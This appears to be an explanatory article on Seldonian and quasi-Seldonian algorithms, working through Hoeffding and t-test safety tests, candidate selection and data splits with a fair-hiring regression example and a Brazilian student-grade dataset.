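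The two settings also differ in how much data they require. In Hoeffding's bound, the allowance for sampling error is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of observations. Cutting δ from 5 percent to 0.5 percent takes about 1.8 times as much data for the same allowance, while halving the allowance takes four times as much. A user can therefore often choose a small δ, but may struggle to enforce a limit that even the best solutions only just meet, because the allowance must then be very small.

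### PAC guarantees and chance constraints

Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantee as similar in spirit to a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee, a central idea in machine learning theory. Boero and colleagues define a class of predictors as PAC learnable if, for any margin and any δ, some learning rule, given enough samples, returns a predictor whose expected loss is within that margin of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. In both guarantees, the probability is over the random training set.

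In the applicant example, least squares satisfies a PAC guarantee because, with enough data, it gets as close as one likes to the most accurate line, but d ends up at −2/3. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) notes more generally that a PAC solution need not satisfy a constraint. The paper adds a second requirement, so that with probability 1 − δ the result is both close to the best and close to satisfying the constraints. In the version that Boero and colleagues use, a predictor may break a constraint on a small fraction of data points, and the guarantee holds only when the sample is large enough.

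A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy its constraint at any sample size, even with ten applicants, and g must be zero or less, with no extra margin. It can do this because it may return "No Solution Found". But the constraint does not require accuracy. A Seldonian algorithm can return lines far worse than the best acceptable one, or rarely return a line at all.

Chance constraints look even more like the Seldonian formula. Thomas and colleagues trace them to work by Charnes and Cooper in 1959, and they have the form

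Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here θ is fixed and W is the random part, such as a robot's future surroundings. The formula requires a solution to work in most situations. For example, a neural network might have to avoid harming anyone in 99.9 percent of them, which corresponds to the 0.1 percent limit in the tumor example. Thomas and colleagues write in the preprint that a chance constraint limits the probability that a solution causes harm, whereas they limit the probability that an algorithm returns a solution that is too likely to cause harm.

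The standard methods for chance constraints also assume that the user knows the distribution of W. In the applicant example, someone who knew the distribution could calculate the acceptable slopes by hand, as above, and would hardly need training data. Some variants require less knowledge. Ambiguous chance constraints require only a known set of distributions that contains the true one, and scenario methods require only samples. In *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), each sample is a constraint, such as a condition that a decision must meet in one possible situation. With enough samples, the theory guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the decision's probability of violating a new random constraint is below a chosen tolerance. The confidence level and tolerance play much the same roles as 1 − δ and the 0.1 percent in the tumor example.

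Thomas and colleagues write that these variants tend to rely on strong assumptions about the form of the problem, and that they knew of none that could handle the applicant example. One difficulty is that d compares the averages of two groups. A single applicant can't violate a limit on d, so the employer's requirement can't be split into one constraint per sampled person.

### A limit or a penalty weight

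Instead of setting a limit, the employer could add a penalty for unfairness to the objective and maximize

f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|,

where MSE is the mean squared error and λ (lambda) sets how heavily unfairness counts. If λ is too small, the line remains unfair, and if it is too large, the line gives up more accuracy than necessary. Thomas and colleagues ran simulations with many values of λ and found that about 4.9 was the smallest that brought the average size of d below 0.1. The preprint adds that half this value would leave the discrimination well above the limit, and that twice the value would raise the error needlessly. An employer could not have found the right value this way, because the simulations used far more data than any employer would have.

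The figure of 4.9 is uncertain because the preprint gives 4.9 in the text but 4.0 in a caption, and solving the formula for the whole population gives only about 0.85. The argument doesn't depend on which value is right. At half of 0.85, |d| is 0.38, almost four times the limit. Doubling 0.85 brings d to 0 but raises the mean squared error to 1, when an error of 0.91 would have been enough to meet the limit.

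The right λ also depends on facts that the employer doesn't know. If the noise in the résumé scores had a quarter of its current variance, the weight needed for the same limit would fall from 0.85 to about 0.14. The limit ε would still be 0.1, meaning a tenth of a point of aptitude. Thomas and colleagues consider ε easier to choose because it is in the same units as the prediction errors, which the user understands without analyzing any data. Methods that compute all the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness still leave the user to pick one, which amounts to choosing λ.

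Prinster and colleagues describe the same gap in methods for improving policies. Users want to keep risk below some level, but the algorithms require them to set a penalty weight or a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. Users then have to learn by trial and error which setting produces the level of risk they want, and this uses up data.

Even with a well-chosen λ, the penalty doesn't protect against an unlucky sample, because it depends only on the sample value of d. A line can have a d of 0 on the employer's 1,000 applicants and a much larger d in the population.

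Choosing ε can still require difficult judgments. An employer can understand a limit of 0.1 without knowing that it will raise the mean squared error by 36 percent, and might have preferred a limit of 0.2 with a smaller increase in error. A penalty suits goals that the user is willing to trade against each other, and Thomas and colleagues don't want to replace it there. They recommend a behavioral constraint where avoiding some behavior matters more than the main objective, and they note that an algorithm can use both a penalty and a constraint.

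### Several constraints at once

In the Seldonian optimization problem, each constraint has its own probability statement. If an employer sets two constraints, each with a δ of 5 percent, the algorithm may break each one in up to 5 percent of training sets. The failures can fall in different training sets, so the chance of breaking at least one constraint can reach 10 percent.

An employer who wants two constraints, g′(θ) ≤ 0 and g″(θ) ≤ 0, to hold together with 95 percent probability can write them as a single constraint. Thomas and colleagues define a combined function that is 0 if both hold and 1 otherwise, and give it one δ of 5 percent. For example, the employer might want |d| to be at most 0.1 and the mean squared error at most 0.95. Among lines with an intercept of 0, the combined function is 0 for slopes between 0.95 and about 0.97. An algorithm can't estimate this function by averaging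 over applicants, because no single applicant shows whether both limits hold. It can instead bound each part separately and split the 5 percent between the two bounds, which the union bound allows.

Some combinations of constraints cannot be satisfied. Suppose the employer wants the two groups' average predictions, as well as their average errors, to differ by at most 0.1. The average predictions differ by 2θ₁, so the slope would have to be between −0.05 and 0.05, but the limit on d requires a slope between 0.95 and 1.05. The combined function is then 1 for every line, and an algorithm that satisfies the constraint has to return "No Solution Found" for at least 95 percent of training sets.

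## Job applicants: why the safety test gives the guarantee

For the employer's problem, Thomas and colleagues designed a Seldonian algorithm called non-discriminatory linear regression, or NDLR. It uses 20 percent of the applicants (D1) to choose one line, then uses the other 80 percent (D2) to test whether |d|, the gap between the two groups' average prediction errors, is at most ε. The guarantee comes from the test alone, although the way NDLR chooses the line affects how often the line passes.

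### How the test works

NDLR pairs the first applicant from group A in D2 with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on until one group runs out. For each pair it calculates

Z = (prediction error for the applicant from A) − (prediction error for the applicant from B),

where a prediction error is the predicted aptitude minus the true one. Suppose the line predicts 1.2 for a woman whose aptitude is 1.0, and −0.5 for a man whose aptitude is −0.9. The errors are 0.2 and 0.4, so Z is −0.2. One pair is weak evidence, but the average of Z over all possible pairs is exactly d.

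Pairing reduces a comparison of two groups to a single average, which Hoeffding's inequality can bound. But it wastes data when the groups differ in size, because NDLR ignores anyone left without a partner. If D2 contains 40,000 applicants, they form 20,000 pairs when the groups are the same size, but only 4,000 when group B makes up a tenth of the applicants.

The limit on d applies in both directions, so NDLR needs an upper bound on the mean of Z and another on the mean of −Z. It allows each bound a failure probability of δ/2. With m pairs, the two bounds are

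Z̄ + b√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) and −Z̄ + b√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where Z̄ is the sample average of Z and b is the range of Z. If both bounds are at most ε, NDLR returns the line. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose for now that Z always lies between −3 and 3, so b = 6. The employer has set ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 percent, and the candidate line has a sample average of 0.03. The result depends on the number of pairs:

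| Pairs in D2 | Allowance for sampling error | Bound on d | Bound on −d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.407 | 0.437 | 0.377 | No Solution Found |
| 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.152 | No Solution Found |
| 20,000 | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.028 | Line returned |

The first row shows the employer with 1,000 past applicants, 800 of whom are in D2. No line can pass the safety test with this much data, because the allowance alone is four times the limit. Even a line with a sample average of exactly 0 would need about 6,600 pairs to pass, which requires about 16,600 applicants in all. The line in the table would need about 13,600 pairs.

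### What b has to be

The formula is valid only if b is the range of Z, meaning the width of the interval in which Z can fall. The published pseudocode describes b in three different ways: as the range of the variable being averaged, an upper bound on the range of possible prediction errors, and an upper bound on the size of one prediction error.

These numbers can differ by a factor of four. If every prediction error lies between −1.5 and 1.5, its size is at most 1.5 and its range is 3. Z is the difference between two such errors, so it can lie anywhere from −3 to 3, a range of 6. An employer who entered 1.5 for b would get an allowance a quarter as large as it should be. Hoeffding's inequality would then guarantee only that each bound's chance of being too low is at most 79 percent, instead of 2.5 percent. If the employer entered 3, the limit would be 40 percent.

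### Where the allowance comes from

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sample average falls far below the true average. For m independent observations with range b,

Pr(true average − sample average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2mt²/b²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the allowance b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). NDLR's two bounds use this allowance with δ/2 in place of δ.

The proof of the inequality starts by adding up how far the observations fall below the true average, multiplying the total by a positive number s, and taking the exponential. A nonnegative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so a limit on the average of this exponential also limits the chance of a large shortfall. Because the observations are independent, the average of the exponential is the product of one factor per observation. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most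 exp(s²b²/8) if the observation has range b. The probability that the average of the m observations falls short by at least t is therefore at most exp(ms²b²/8 − smt). This bound is smallest when s = 4t/b², where it equals exp(−2mt²/b²).

The argument uses independence once, the range once, and nothing else about the distribution.

### The proof of the guarantee

NDLR fails if it returns a line with |d| above ε. The following argument shows that this happens for at most a fraction δ of training sets.

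1. Fix the candidate data D1, along with any random numbers that the search uses. The candidate line is then fixed too, and so is its true d, although nobody knows the value.
2. The applicants in D2 are independent of those in D1. Fixing D1 therefore leaves D2 an ordinary random sample, and the values of Z for this line are independent observations whose true average is d.
3. If |d| is at most ε, returning the line is not a failure. If d is above ε, NDLR returns the line only if the upper bound on d is at most ε, which means that the bound is below the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most δ/2. If d is below −ε, the same reasoning applies to the bound on −d. In every case the chance of failure is at most δ.
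4. This holds for every possible D1. The overall chance of failure is the average of these chances over all the D1 that the employer might have drawn, and an average of numbers that are all at most δ is at most δ.

In symbols, with g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε,

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = E[Pr(g(a(D)) > 0 | D1)] ≤ δ.

"No Solution Found" never counts as a failure, because g is zero or less for it by definition.

The overall probability of returning an unfair line is usually well below δ. Suppose 30 percent of candidate data sets lead to an unfair line, and each of those lines has a 5 percent chance of passing the safety test. The algorithm then returns an unfair line for 1.5 percent of training sets.

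With Hoeffding's inequality the rate can be lower still, because the inequality has to hold even for the most spread-out distribution with a given range. In the invented population, the values of Z for a line with slope 0.95 have a standard deviation of about 1.35, so an allowance based on b = 6 is about six standard errors. A line just over the limit would pass less than one time in a billion, although the guarantee allows up to 5 percent.

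The proof works for any sample size and any division of the data that doesn't depend on what the records contain. It also works with any other valid upper bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses Student's t-test for language models, which gives only an approximate bound. An appendix to the paper gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality instead.

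The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm found the candidate. According to UMass's tutorial, the algorithm is Seldonian however it computes the candidate, provided that it doesn't use D2. The employer could draw a line by hand or use a buggy search program, and the guarantee would still hold. A bad candidate would usually fail the test.

The safety test can accept or reject a solution from any source, if the people who trained it had no access to D2. It can't adjust a solution to make it safer, and in that sense Prinster and colleagues are right that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate an existing solution that someone else's algorithm trained.

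### Why the candidate must not depend on the safety data

If the choice of line depends on D2, the second step of the proof fails. Knowing which line was chosen then gives information about D2, so the values of Z no longer behave like a fresh sample with true average d.

Suppose the employer tries the 20 unfair lines from the earlier example on D2. There can be a 64 percent chance that at least one passes by luck. If the employer then chooses one that passed to be the candidate, it is certain to pass the safety test, which repeats the same calculation. The choice of candidate now depends on D2, even though the 20 lines don't.

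A flexible model can exploit the safety data far more thoroughly. For example, a program could return the recorded aptitude for every applicant in D2 and predict 2X/3 for anyone else, where X is the résumé score. It makes no errors on D2, so every Z is 0. With 20,000 pairs, both bounds are 0.058 and the program always passes. For new applicants, it makes the same predictions as the least squares line, with a d of −0.67.

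A straight line has only a slope and an intercept, so it can't closely fit each of 40,000 people, and Hoeffding's allowance is very cautious. Choosing the line on the same data as the safety test would therefore probably do little harm in the employer's case. But the proof would no longer apply, and the designer would need another argument that accounts for all the lines the search might have chosen.

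One such argument relies on testing a fixed list of candidates and dividing the permitted error among all the tests. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) does this for prediction methods that guide clinical decisions. It tests every candidate policy for coverage (how often its set of diagnoses includes the right one) and for harmful actions in severe cases, both overall and in particular groups of patients. With 20 policies, there are 100 tests in all, including four safety tests for each policy. If the total permitted error is 5 percent, each test gets 0.05 percent.

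All the bounds then hold simultaneously with 95 percent probability, so the user may compare the policies that pass and choose the best one, even using the same safety data. The guarantee applies to coverage and harm, but not to how useful the chosen policy is. The list of candidates must be final before anyone looks at the test results, and adding candidates after seeing failures would require a new argument for the guarantee.

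Testing more candidates requires only modestly more data, because the allowance depends on the permitted error δ only through its logarithm. If the employer tested 50 lines instead of one and divided δ among them, it would need about twice as many pairs for the same allowance. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether testing several candidates would work better in practice than testing one.

### Several constraints

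When a user sets several constraints, the code in UMass' *Safety Test* checks them in turn and rejects the candidate as soon as any upper bound is above zero. Each extra constraint adds another chance of a misleading bound, so one might expect the risks to add up, as they can for Seldonian algorithms in general.

When a single candidate has to pass every test, the tests' error probabilities are not added together. For a fixed D1, the candidate is also fixed. If it meets all the constraints, returning it is not a failure. If it violates any constraint, say the second, the algorithm can return it only if the second test wrongly passes, which has probability at most δ₂. Requiring it to pass the other tests too can't increase the chance of returning it. So whichever constraints the candidate violates, the chance of returning it is at most the largest δ. Averaging over D1 gives the same limit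 for the algorithm as a whole. With two constraints at 5 percent each, the chance of returning a solution that violates either is at most 5 percent.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, describe a product that must meet several standards to be acceptable. If each standard has its own test with an error rate of at most α, and the buyer accepts the product only when it passes every test, the chance of accepting a product that falls short on any standard is at most α. They attribute the method to Gleser (1973) and Berger (1982).

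By the same reasoning, NDLR doesn't need to divide δ between its two bounds. A line's d can't be above ε and below −ε at once, so a given candidate can violate only one side of the limit. Each bound could use the full 5 percent, and the proof would still give 5 percent overall. Thomas and colleagues split δ because they require both bounds to hold together with probability 1 − δ, which is valid but stricter than necessary. Without the split, the line in the table would need about 11,000 pairs instead of 13,600.

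Tests of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent already work this way. A company must show that the ratio of their average effects on a measurement, such as the drug's concentration in the blood, is neither too low nor too high. The standard procedure tests each limit at the 5 percent level, and the overall error rate is still 5 percent.

The employer who wants |d| to be at most 0.1 and the mean squared error to be at most 0.95 can also give each test the full 5 percent, even though both limits must hold at the same time.

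δ has to be split when one constraint combines several separately bounded quantities. Suppose a user wants the false negative rate for men to exceed the rate for women by at most 0.1. An algorithm might calculate an upper bound for men and a lower bound for women, then subtract the second from the first. A mistake in either bound could let an unfair classifier through, so their chances of failure add up, and the total must not exceed δ.

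Extra constraints make it harder for a good candidate to pass. If a candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33 percent of the time. Saikali and Berger note that tests built this way often have poor power, meaning they often fail to accept products that meet the standards.

They also construct tests that accept more often at the same error rate, but these can give strange results. A p-value is the smallest error rate at which a product would pass the test, so a low one is strong evidence that the product meets the standard. With two standards and a 5 percent limit on the error rate, one of the new tests accepts a product whose p-values are both 48 percent but rejects one whose p-values are 1 and 7 percent. The construction also requires independent evidence for the two standards, whereas a safety test usually checks all its constraints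 on the same D2.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee requires independent data. If repeat applicants each appear in the records ten times, 20,000 pairs might contain only as much information as 2,000. The correct allowance would then be 0.18, but NDLR would use 0.058. Some of these applicants would have records in both D1 and D2, so the candidate would no longer be independent of the safety data.

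The order of the records can matter too. The UMass code puts the first 40 percent into D1 without shuffling. This is harmless if the records are independent draws from one population. But if a file lists applicants from oldest to newest and the population has changed over the years, D2 contains only the more recent applicants.

Thomas and colleagues say that all résumé scores and aptitudes in the example lie between −3 and 3, but they draw them from normal distributions, which have no limits. About 2 percent of group A's aptitudes and about 8 percent of its résumé scores are above 3. For a line with slope 1, about 3 percent of the values of Z fall outside the range from −3 to 3 that gave b = 6. Hoeffding's inequality requires all values of Z to lie within a known range, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to this population.

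The formula still gives a valid bound here, because it also holds when Z is normally distributed and b is at least twice the standard deviation of Z. For a line with slope 1, that minimum is about 2.8. But the employer would have to know that Z is normal and roughly how much it varies, and the reason to use Hoeffding's inequality was to avoid needing that knowledge.

A real employer could use a rating scale with fixed ends. If ratings run from −3 to 3 and the employer limits predictions to the same scale, a prediction error lies between −6 and 6 and Z lies between −12 and 12. The range is then 24 instead of 6, and the number of pairs required in the line in the table would rise to about 217,000, 16 times as many as before. The t-test avoids this increase because it uses the variation in the sample instead of the range.

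Capping extreme values, as in the advertising work, would not solve the problem. Capping can only lower an average, so it is safe when computing a lower bound on clicks. But the employer needs an upper bound on unfairness, and a cap could hide some of that unfairness.

**Future applicants like those in the sample.** The proof applies only to d in the population that D2 was drawn from. Suppose a line with slope 0.96 passes the test, and its d is −0.08, within the limit of 0.1. A new recruitment campaign then changes who applies, so that the average aptitudes in the two groups move from 1 and −1 to 1.5 and −1.5. The same line now has a d of −0.12, which is outside the limit. Thomas and colleagues suggest future work on bounds that allow for small changes of this kind.

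An employer's sample may differ from the population of applicants from the start. In the example, the employer knows every past applicant's aptitude from their performance at work. A real employer sees only the performance of the people it hired, so the test would bound d for people like them and could miss unfairness toward the wider pool of applicants.

The guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with D2. An attacker who corrupts only D1 can't break the guarantee, because the proof holds for any candidate. Researchers have published a security analysis of Seldonian algorithms under attacks on their data. In the employer's case, suppose a line has a d of 0.12 and D2 contains 20,000 genuine pairs. The line passes only if its sample average is about 0.04 or less. An attacker could lower the average that far by adding about 500 forged pairs with Z = −3, equal to 2.5 percent of the genuine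 ones.

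## Student grades: choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

A safety test can only accept or reject a candidate, so an algorithm is useful only if its candidates have a good chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues tested their methods for finding such candidates on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's grade point average (GPA) in the first three semesters at university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They required the average prediction errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05, with δ set to 5 percent.

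### Why the most accurate candidate fails

If candidate selection chose the line with the smallest squared error on D1, the algorithm would almost always return "No Solution Found". For the students, that line has a discrimination statistic d of about −0.28, so on average it underestimates women relative to men by more than a quarter of a grade point. The limit on the size of d is 0.05. Most of the 43,303 students are in D2, so the safety test has enough data to detect the violation, and more data would make rejection more certain.

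Choosing a candidate by the objective alone can work when solutions that do well on the objective also tend to satisfy the constraint. This was true in the advertising case, where the company wanted more clicks and required at least as many as before. In the student case, the objective and the constraint conflict, so the algorithm has to search for the most accurate line among those it predicts will pass the safety test.

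### The algorithm, line by line

The supplement to the *Science* article gives a general-purpose algorithm that does this. Besides the data, the set of possible solutions and δ, the user supplies two functions:

- f̂(θ, D) estimates from data how useful a solution is. For the students, it is the mean squared error with a minus sign.
- ĝ(θ, D) returns a list of independent estimates of g(θ), each of which is right on average.

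For the students, the second function can use the same pairs as the job applicant example. Z is the difference between the two prediction errors, the woman's minus the man's. The user sets one constraint for each direction of the limit, with Z − 0.05 and −Z − 0.05 as the estimates. Using |Z| − 0.05 instead would be a mistake, because |Z| is large for most pairs even when the line is fair. For example, if Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, |Z| averages about 0.8.

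With a single constraint, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Split D into D1 and D2.
2. Among the solutions for which (average of ĝ on D1) + 2 × t × (standard deviation of ĝ on D1) ÷ √|D2| is at most 0, find the one with the highest f̂ on D1. This is the candidate, θc.
3. Return θc if (average of ĝ on D2) + t × (standard deviation of ĝ on D2) ÷ √|D2| is at most 0.
4. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

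Here |D2| is the number of estimates that D2 provides, and t, which depends on δ and |D2|, comes from a statistical table. If there are several constraints, the candidate must meet the condition in each step for every constraint.

Step 2 predicts the result of the safety test in Step 3 by applying nearly the same formula to D1. The prediction uses the size of D2 because the safety test will average that many estimates. With a 20/80 split, using the size of D1 instead would double the predicted allowance for sampling error. Step 2 uses only the number of records in D2, not their contents, so the candidate remains independent of the safety data and the proof of the guarantee still applies.

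The factor of 2 in step 2 is the only other difference between the two formulas. It makes the prediction pessimistic on purpose.

### Student's t bound

The formula in step 3 is the upper bound from Student's t-test. ("Student" was the pen name of the statistician William Gosset.) It can be far tighter than Hoeffding's bound because it depends on the variation in the sample instead of the range of possible values.

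Suppose D2 contains 2,500 pairs of students and the standard deviation of Z is 1. With a failure probability of 2.5 percent for each side of the limit, t is 1.96 and the allowance is 1.96 ÷ √2,500, or about 0.039. A line whose sample average is 0.01 passes because its bound of 0.049 is just under the limit. Hoeffding's inequality instead uses the widest range Z could have. If grades and predictions both lie between 0 and 4, Z can be anywhere from −8 to 8, a range of 16. The allowance is then about 0.43, and reducing it to 0.039 would take more than 120 times as many pairs.

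The drawback is that this method assumes the sample average is normally distributed, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. UMass's tutorial describes this assumption as reasonable for large samples because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. They are exactly normal only if the observations are, and grades aren't normally distributed because they can't go below 0 or above 4.

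The approximation can be poor when the undesirable event is rare. Suppose a user wants a treatment rule to cause a severe reaction in at most 1 percent of patients, and a candidate's true rate is 2 percent. With 100 patients in D2, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them has a reaction. The sample average and standard deviation are then both 0, so the t bound is also 0 and the candidate passes. The test therefore passes this unsafe candidate 13 percent of the time, although its error rate is supposed to be at most 5 percent. With no reactions in the sample, Hoeffding's bound would be about 12 percent, so the candidate would fail.

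Thomas and colleagues defend the t-test because strict bounds can require more data than anyone has, and because scientists already rely on the t-test in high-risk medical research. But they warn that someone could call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian while relying on egregiously false assumptions. They ask researchers to state their assumptions clearly and to check that the failure rate stays close to δ or below it on most problems. They also object to calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian on the condition that people use it only where the average is exactly normal, since real problems won't meet that condition.

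Thomas and colleagues mention a weaker standard for users with too little data even for the t-test. An algorithm could return a solution as long as nobody could use the same data to show with high confidence that it is unfair. This would protect the user from a charge of negligence, but they don't pursue it because it gives no satisfying guarantee about behavior. With very few records, hardly any solution could be shown to be unfair.

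### Searching for the candidate

Many optimization methods can maximize a score but can't enforce a side condition such as the one in step 2. The University of Massachusetts' *Candidate Selection*, the part of the tutorial that turns this step into code, builds the condition into the score:

- If every predicted bound is at most 0, the score is f̂(θ, D1).
- Otherwise, the score is −100,000 minus the sum of the predicted bounds that are above 0.

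The large penalty keeps the search from choosing a solution predicted to fail when it has found one predicted to pass. The second part of the penalty gives the search a direction, as the predicted bound did in the advertising algorithm. The code starts from the least squares line, which will often be predicted to fail. If every line predicted to fail scored exactly −100,000, the score wouldn't show whether a small change was an improvement.

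If the search finds no line that is predicted to pass, the algorithm picks one with a low total of positive bounds and runs the safety test on it anyway. The line may still pass, because the prediction doubles the allowance used in the test. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the test's allowance will be 0.04, and the line's average is 0 on both halves of the data. The predicted bound is 0.08, which is over the limit, but the bound in the safety test is 0.04, so the line passes.

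A penalty of 100,000 is large enough for the tutorial's small example but not for every problem. If a model predicts incomes in dollars and is typically wrong by $1,000, its mean squared error is about 1,000,000. A line predicted to pass would score about −1,000,000, far below the score of a line predicted to fail, so the search would choose the line predicted to fail. The guarantee would still hold, but the algorithm would return "No Solution Found" needlessly. The pseudocode in the supplement uses a penalty of b², which no squared error can exceed because b is a limit on the size of a prediction error.

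The algorithm spends most of its running time searching for a candidate. Thomas and colleagues used gradient descent for regression and CMA-ES, the optimizer from the advertising work, for classification. They leave open whether a faster search is possible, which matters most for very large data sets. The tutorial uses Powell's method, a general-purpose optimizer that needs no derivatives.

### Why the prediction doubles the allowance

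UMass's tutorial calls the doubling "a hack". It says the undoubled prediction can work well when the objective and the constraint are aligned, but tends to be overconfident when they conflict, probably because the search overfits D1, finding solutions that look fair on that data partly by luck.

The problem can arise without overfitting. When accuracy and fairness conflict, the most accurate line that satisfies the condition in step 2 only just satisfies it. Without the doubling, that line's average on D1 is exactly good enough to pass the safety test. Its average on D2 is about equally likely to be better or worse, so the line passes only about half the time.

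We can estimate the effect of the doubling with a large-sample approximation. Suppose that only one constraint limits performance. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of estimates from D1 and D2, with n = n₁ + n₂, and let σ be the standard deviation of the estimates. With this much data, t is close to z, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. Let k be the factor in step 2, which is 1 without the doubling and 2 with it.

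1. The search moves the candidate as close to the limit as step 2 allows, so its average on D1 is −kzσ/√n₂.
2. The candidate passes if its average on D2 is at most −zσ/√n₂. The average on D2 can therefore be worse than the one on D1 by up to (k − 1)zσ/√n₂.
3. Both averages estimate the same true value, g(θc), with independent errors. Their difference is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).
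4. Dividing the permitted difference by this standard deviation gives a chance of passing of about Φ((k − 1)z√(n₁/n)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Without the doubling, the chance of passing is Φ(0), or 50 percent. With it, the chance is Φ(z√(|D1|/|D|)). If D1 holds 40 percent of the data and δ = 10 percent, z is 1.28, the square root is 0.63, and the chance is about 79 percent.

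Step 3 treats the candidate's error on D1 as ordinary chance, as if the candidate had not been chosen for its results on D1. That is reasonable for a line with two coefficients. With thousands of weights, there are many more ways for the search to find a candidate that looks fair on D1 by luck, so candidates would pass the safety test less often than the formula predicts.

The doubling makes the candidate somewhat less accurate because it keeps the candidate farther from the limit. In the invented population of job applicants, with a 20/80 split and a limit of 0.1, it raises the candidate's mean squared error by about 4 percent with 10,000 people and about 0.4 percent with a million. In both cases, it raises the chance of passing from 50 percent to about 81 percent.

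The pseudocode for the applicants and students predicts the result from the number of people in D2, but the test averages over pairs, of which there are at most half as many. As a result, the pseudocode doesn't quite double the allowance. If the two groups are the same size, the predicted allowance is only about 1.4 times the real one, and the formula gives about a 64 percent chance of passing instead of 81 percent. The general-purpose algorithm avoids this problem if its |D2| is the number of estimates.

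### Does "No Solution Found" disappear with more data?

The formula does not include the size of the data set. More data makes the averages more precise, but it also lets the search move the candidate closer to the limit, and the two effects cancel out. An algorithm that passes 79 percent of the time with 10,000 records should pass about 79 percent of the time with 10 million.

The tutorial's experiment fits this prediction. The user wants a regression line with as small a mean squared error as possible but requires the error to be between 1.25 and 2.0. The lower limit, which nobody would want in practice, directly conflicts with the objective. Both constraints have a δ of 10 percent, and the code puts 40 percent of the data into D1. The results page, the University of Massachusetts' *Plotting*, covers 12 data sizes from 32 to 65,536, with 1,000 trials of each. The algorithm returns no solution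 when data are scarce. As the data set grows, it returns solutions more often, and the rate levels off at around 80 percent. The errors of the returned lines also fall, from near the middle of the permitted range toward 1.25, as one would expect if the search keeps moving the candidate closer to the limit.

The failure rate in this experiment never exceeded 0.5 percent, although the user accepted 10 percent for each constraint. The same approximation gives a failure rate of about 0.1 percent for large samples. A failure occurs only if the data in D1 make a line look so much better than it is that the difference covers the doubled allowance, and the data in D2 also make it look better than it is.

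An algorithm is consistent if its chance of returning a solution approaches 100 percent as the data grow, provided that some solution satisfies every constraint by some margin. The tutorial leaves open whether its algorithm is consistent. The approximation suggests that the algorithm is not consistent when a constraint conflicts with the objective, because about a fifth of runs would still end in "No Solution Found" even as the data grow.

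The same page mentions a consistency proof for RobinHood, a similar algorithm that learns rules for one-off decisions such as approving loans. The proof assumes that there is a fair solution at least a small fixed distance inside the limit. With enough data, RobinHood's search then rules out every candidate that is too close to the limit. Sampling error shrinks as the data grow while the required distance stays fixed, so eventually the test almost always confirms that the candidate is fair.

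A designer could also use a factor larger than 2. In the tutorial's experiment, a factor of 3 would raise the chance of passing to about 95 percent, but the candidate would be 1.5 times as far from the limit. The extra distance matters little with a lot of data, but it could make a solution much harder to find with a small sample.

### How to split the data

The *Science* article's regression algorithms put 20 percent of the data into D1, while the tutorial uses 40 percent. No split is known to be best in general. A large D2 gives a tighter bound, which allows the candidate to be closer to the limit. A large D1 gives the search a better estimate of which solutions will pass. For 10,000 estimates with a standard deviation of 1, one constraint that conflicts with the objective and δ = 10 percent, the approximation gives these results:

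| Share in D1 | Share in D2 | Chance of passing | Distance inside the limit, measured on D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 72% | 0.029 |
| 40% | 60% | 79% | 0.033 |
| 60% | 40% | 84% | 0.041 |
| 80% | 20% | 87% | 0.057 |

Someone who mainly wants an accurate solution might choose the first row, and someone who mainly wants to avoid "No Solution Found" might choose the last. With a much smaller sample, the last row would be a bad choice because a small D2 could make the allowance larger than the limit, and then no candidate could pass.

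A user who tries several splits and keeps the first one that leads to a solution has to divide δ among the attempts, just as they would when testing several candidates.

*Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents free software meant to help engineers build these algorithms into their own systems, so users don't have to program any of this themselves. Its core library, the Engine, runs candidate selection and the safety test. A second library, Experiments, measures how often an algorithm returns a solution and how often it fails. In one of the toolkit's examples, the Engine makes 200 passes of gradient descent over 400 candidate records, then reports the solution's two coefficients and whether it passed the safety test.

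The user can change the split. One of the Seldonian Toolkit's tutorials sets the safety share to 0.6, the same 40/60 split as in the earlier tutorial. The Engine can also choose a split automatically, according to the Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch*. It creates many artificial data sets by drawing records at random, with repeats, from the candidate data. It then estimates the chance of success for each split it considers by running the algorithm on these data sets and counting how often the candidate passes.

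Using only candidate data keeps the choice of split independent of the safety data. The procedure chooses the split most likely to return a solution, rather than the one that gives the most accurate solution. The table suggests that with plenty of data the procedure would favor a large D1 and a cautious candidate. *SNPL* (2025) learns and tests policies without splitting the data, and compares this method with a version that splits the data by a fraction fixed in advance.

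### Results for job applicants

Thomas and colleagues first tried the algorithms on the invented job applicants, with a limit of 0.1, δ at 5 percent and 200 trials for each size of data set. They compared NDLR, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, with quasi-non-discriminatory linear regression (QNDLR), a version that uses the t-test. NDLR needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half of the trials, while QNDLR needed about 10,000.

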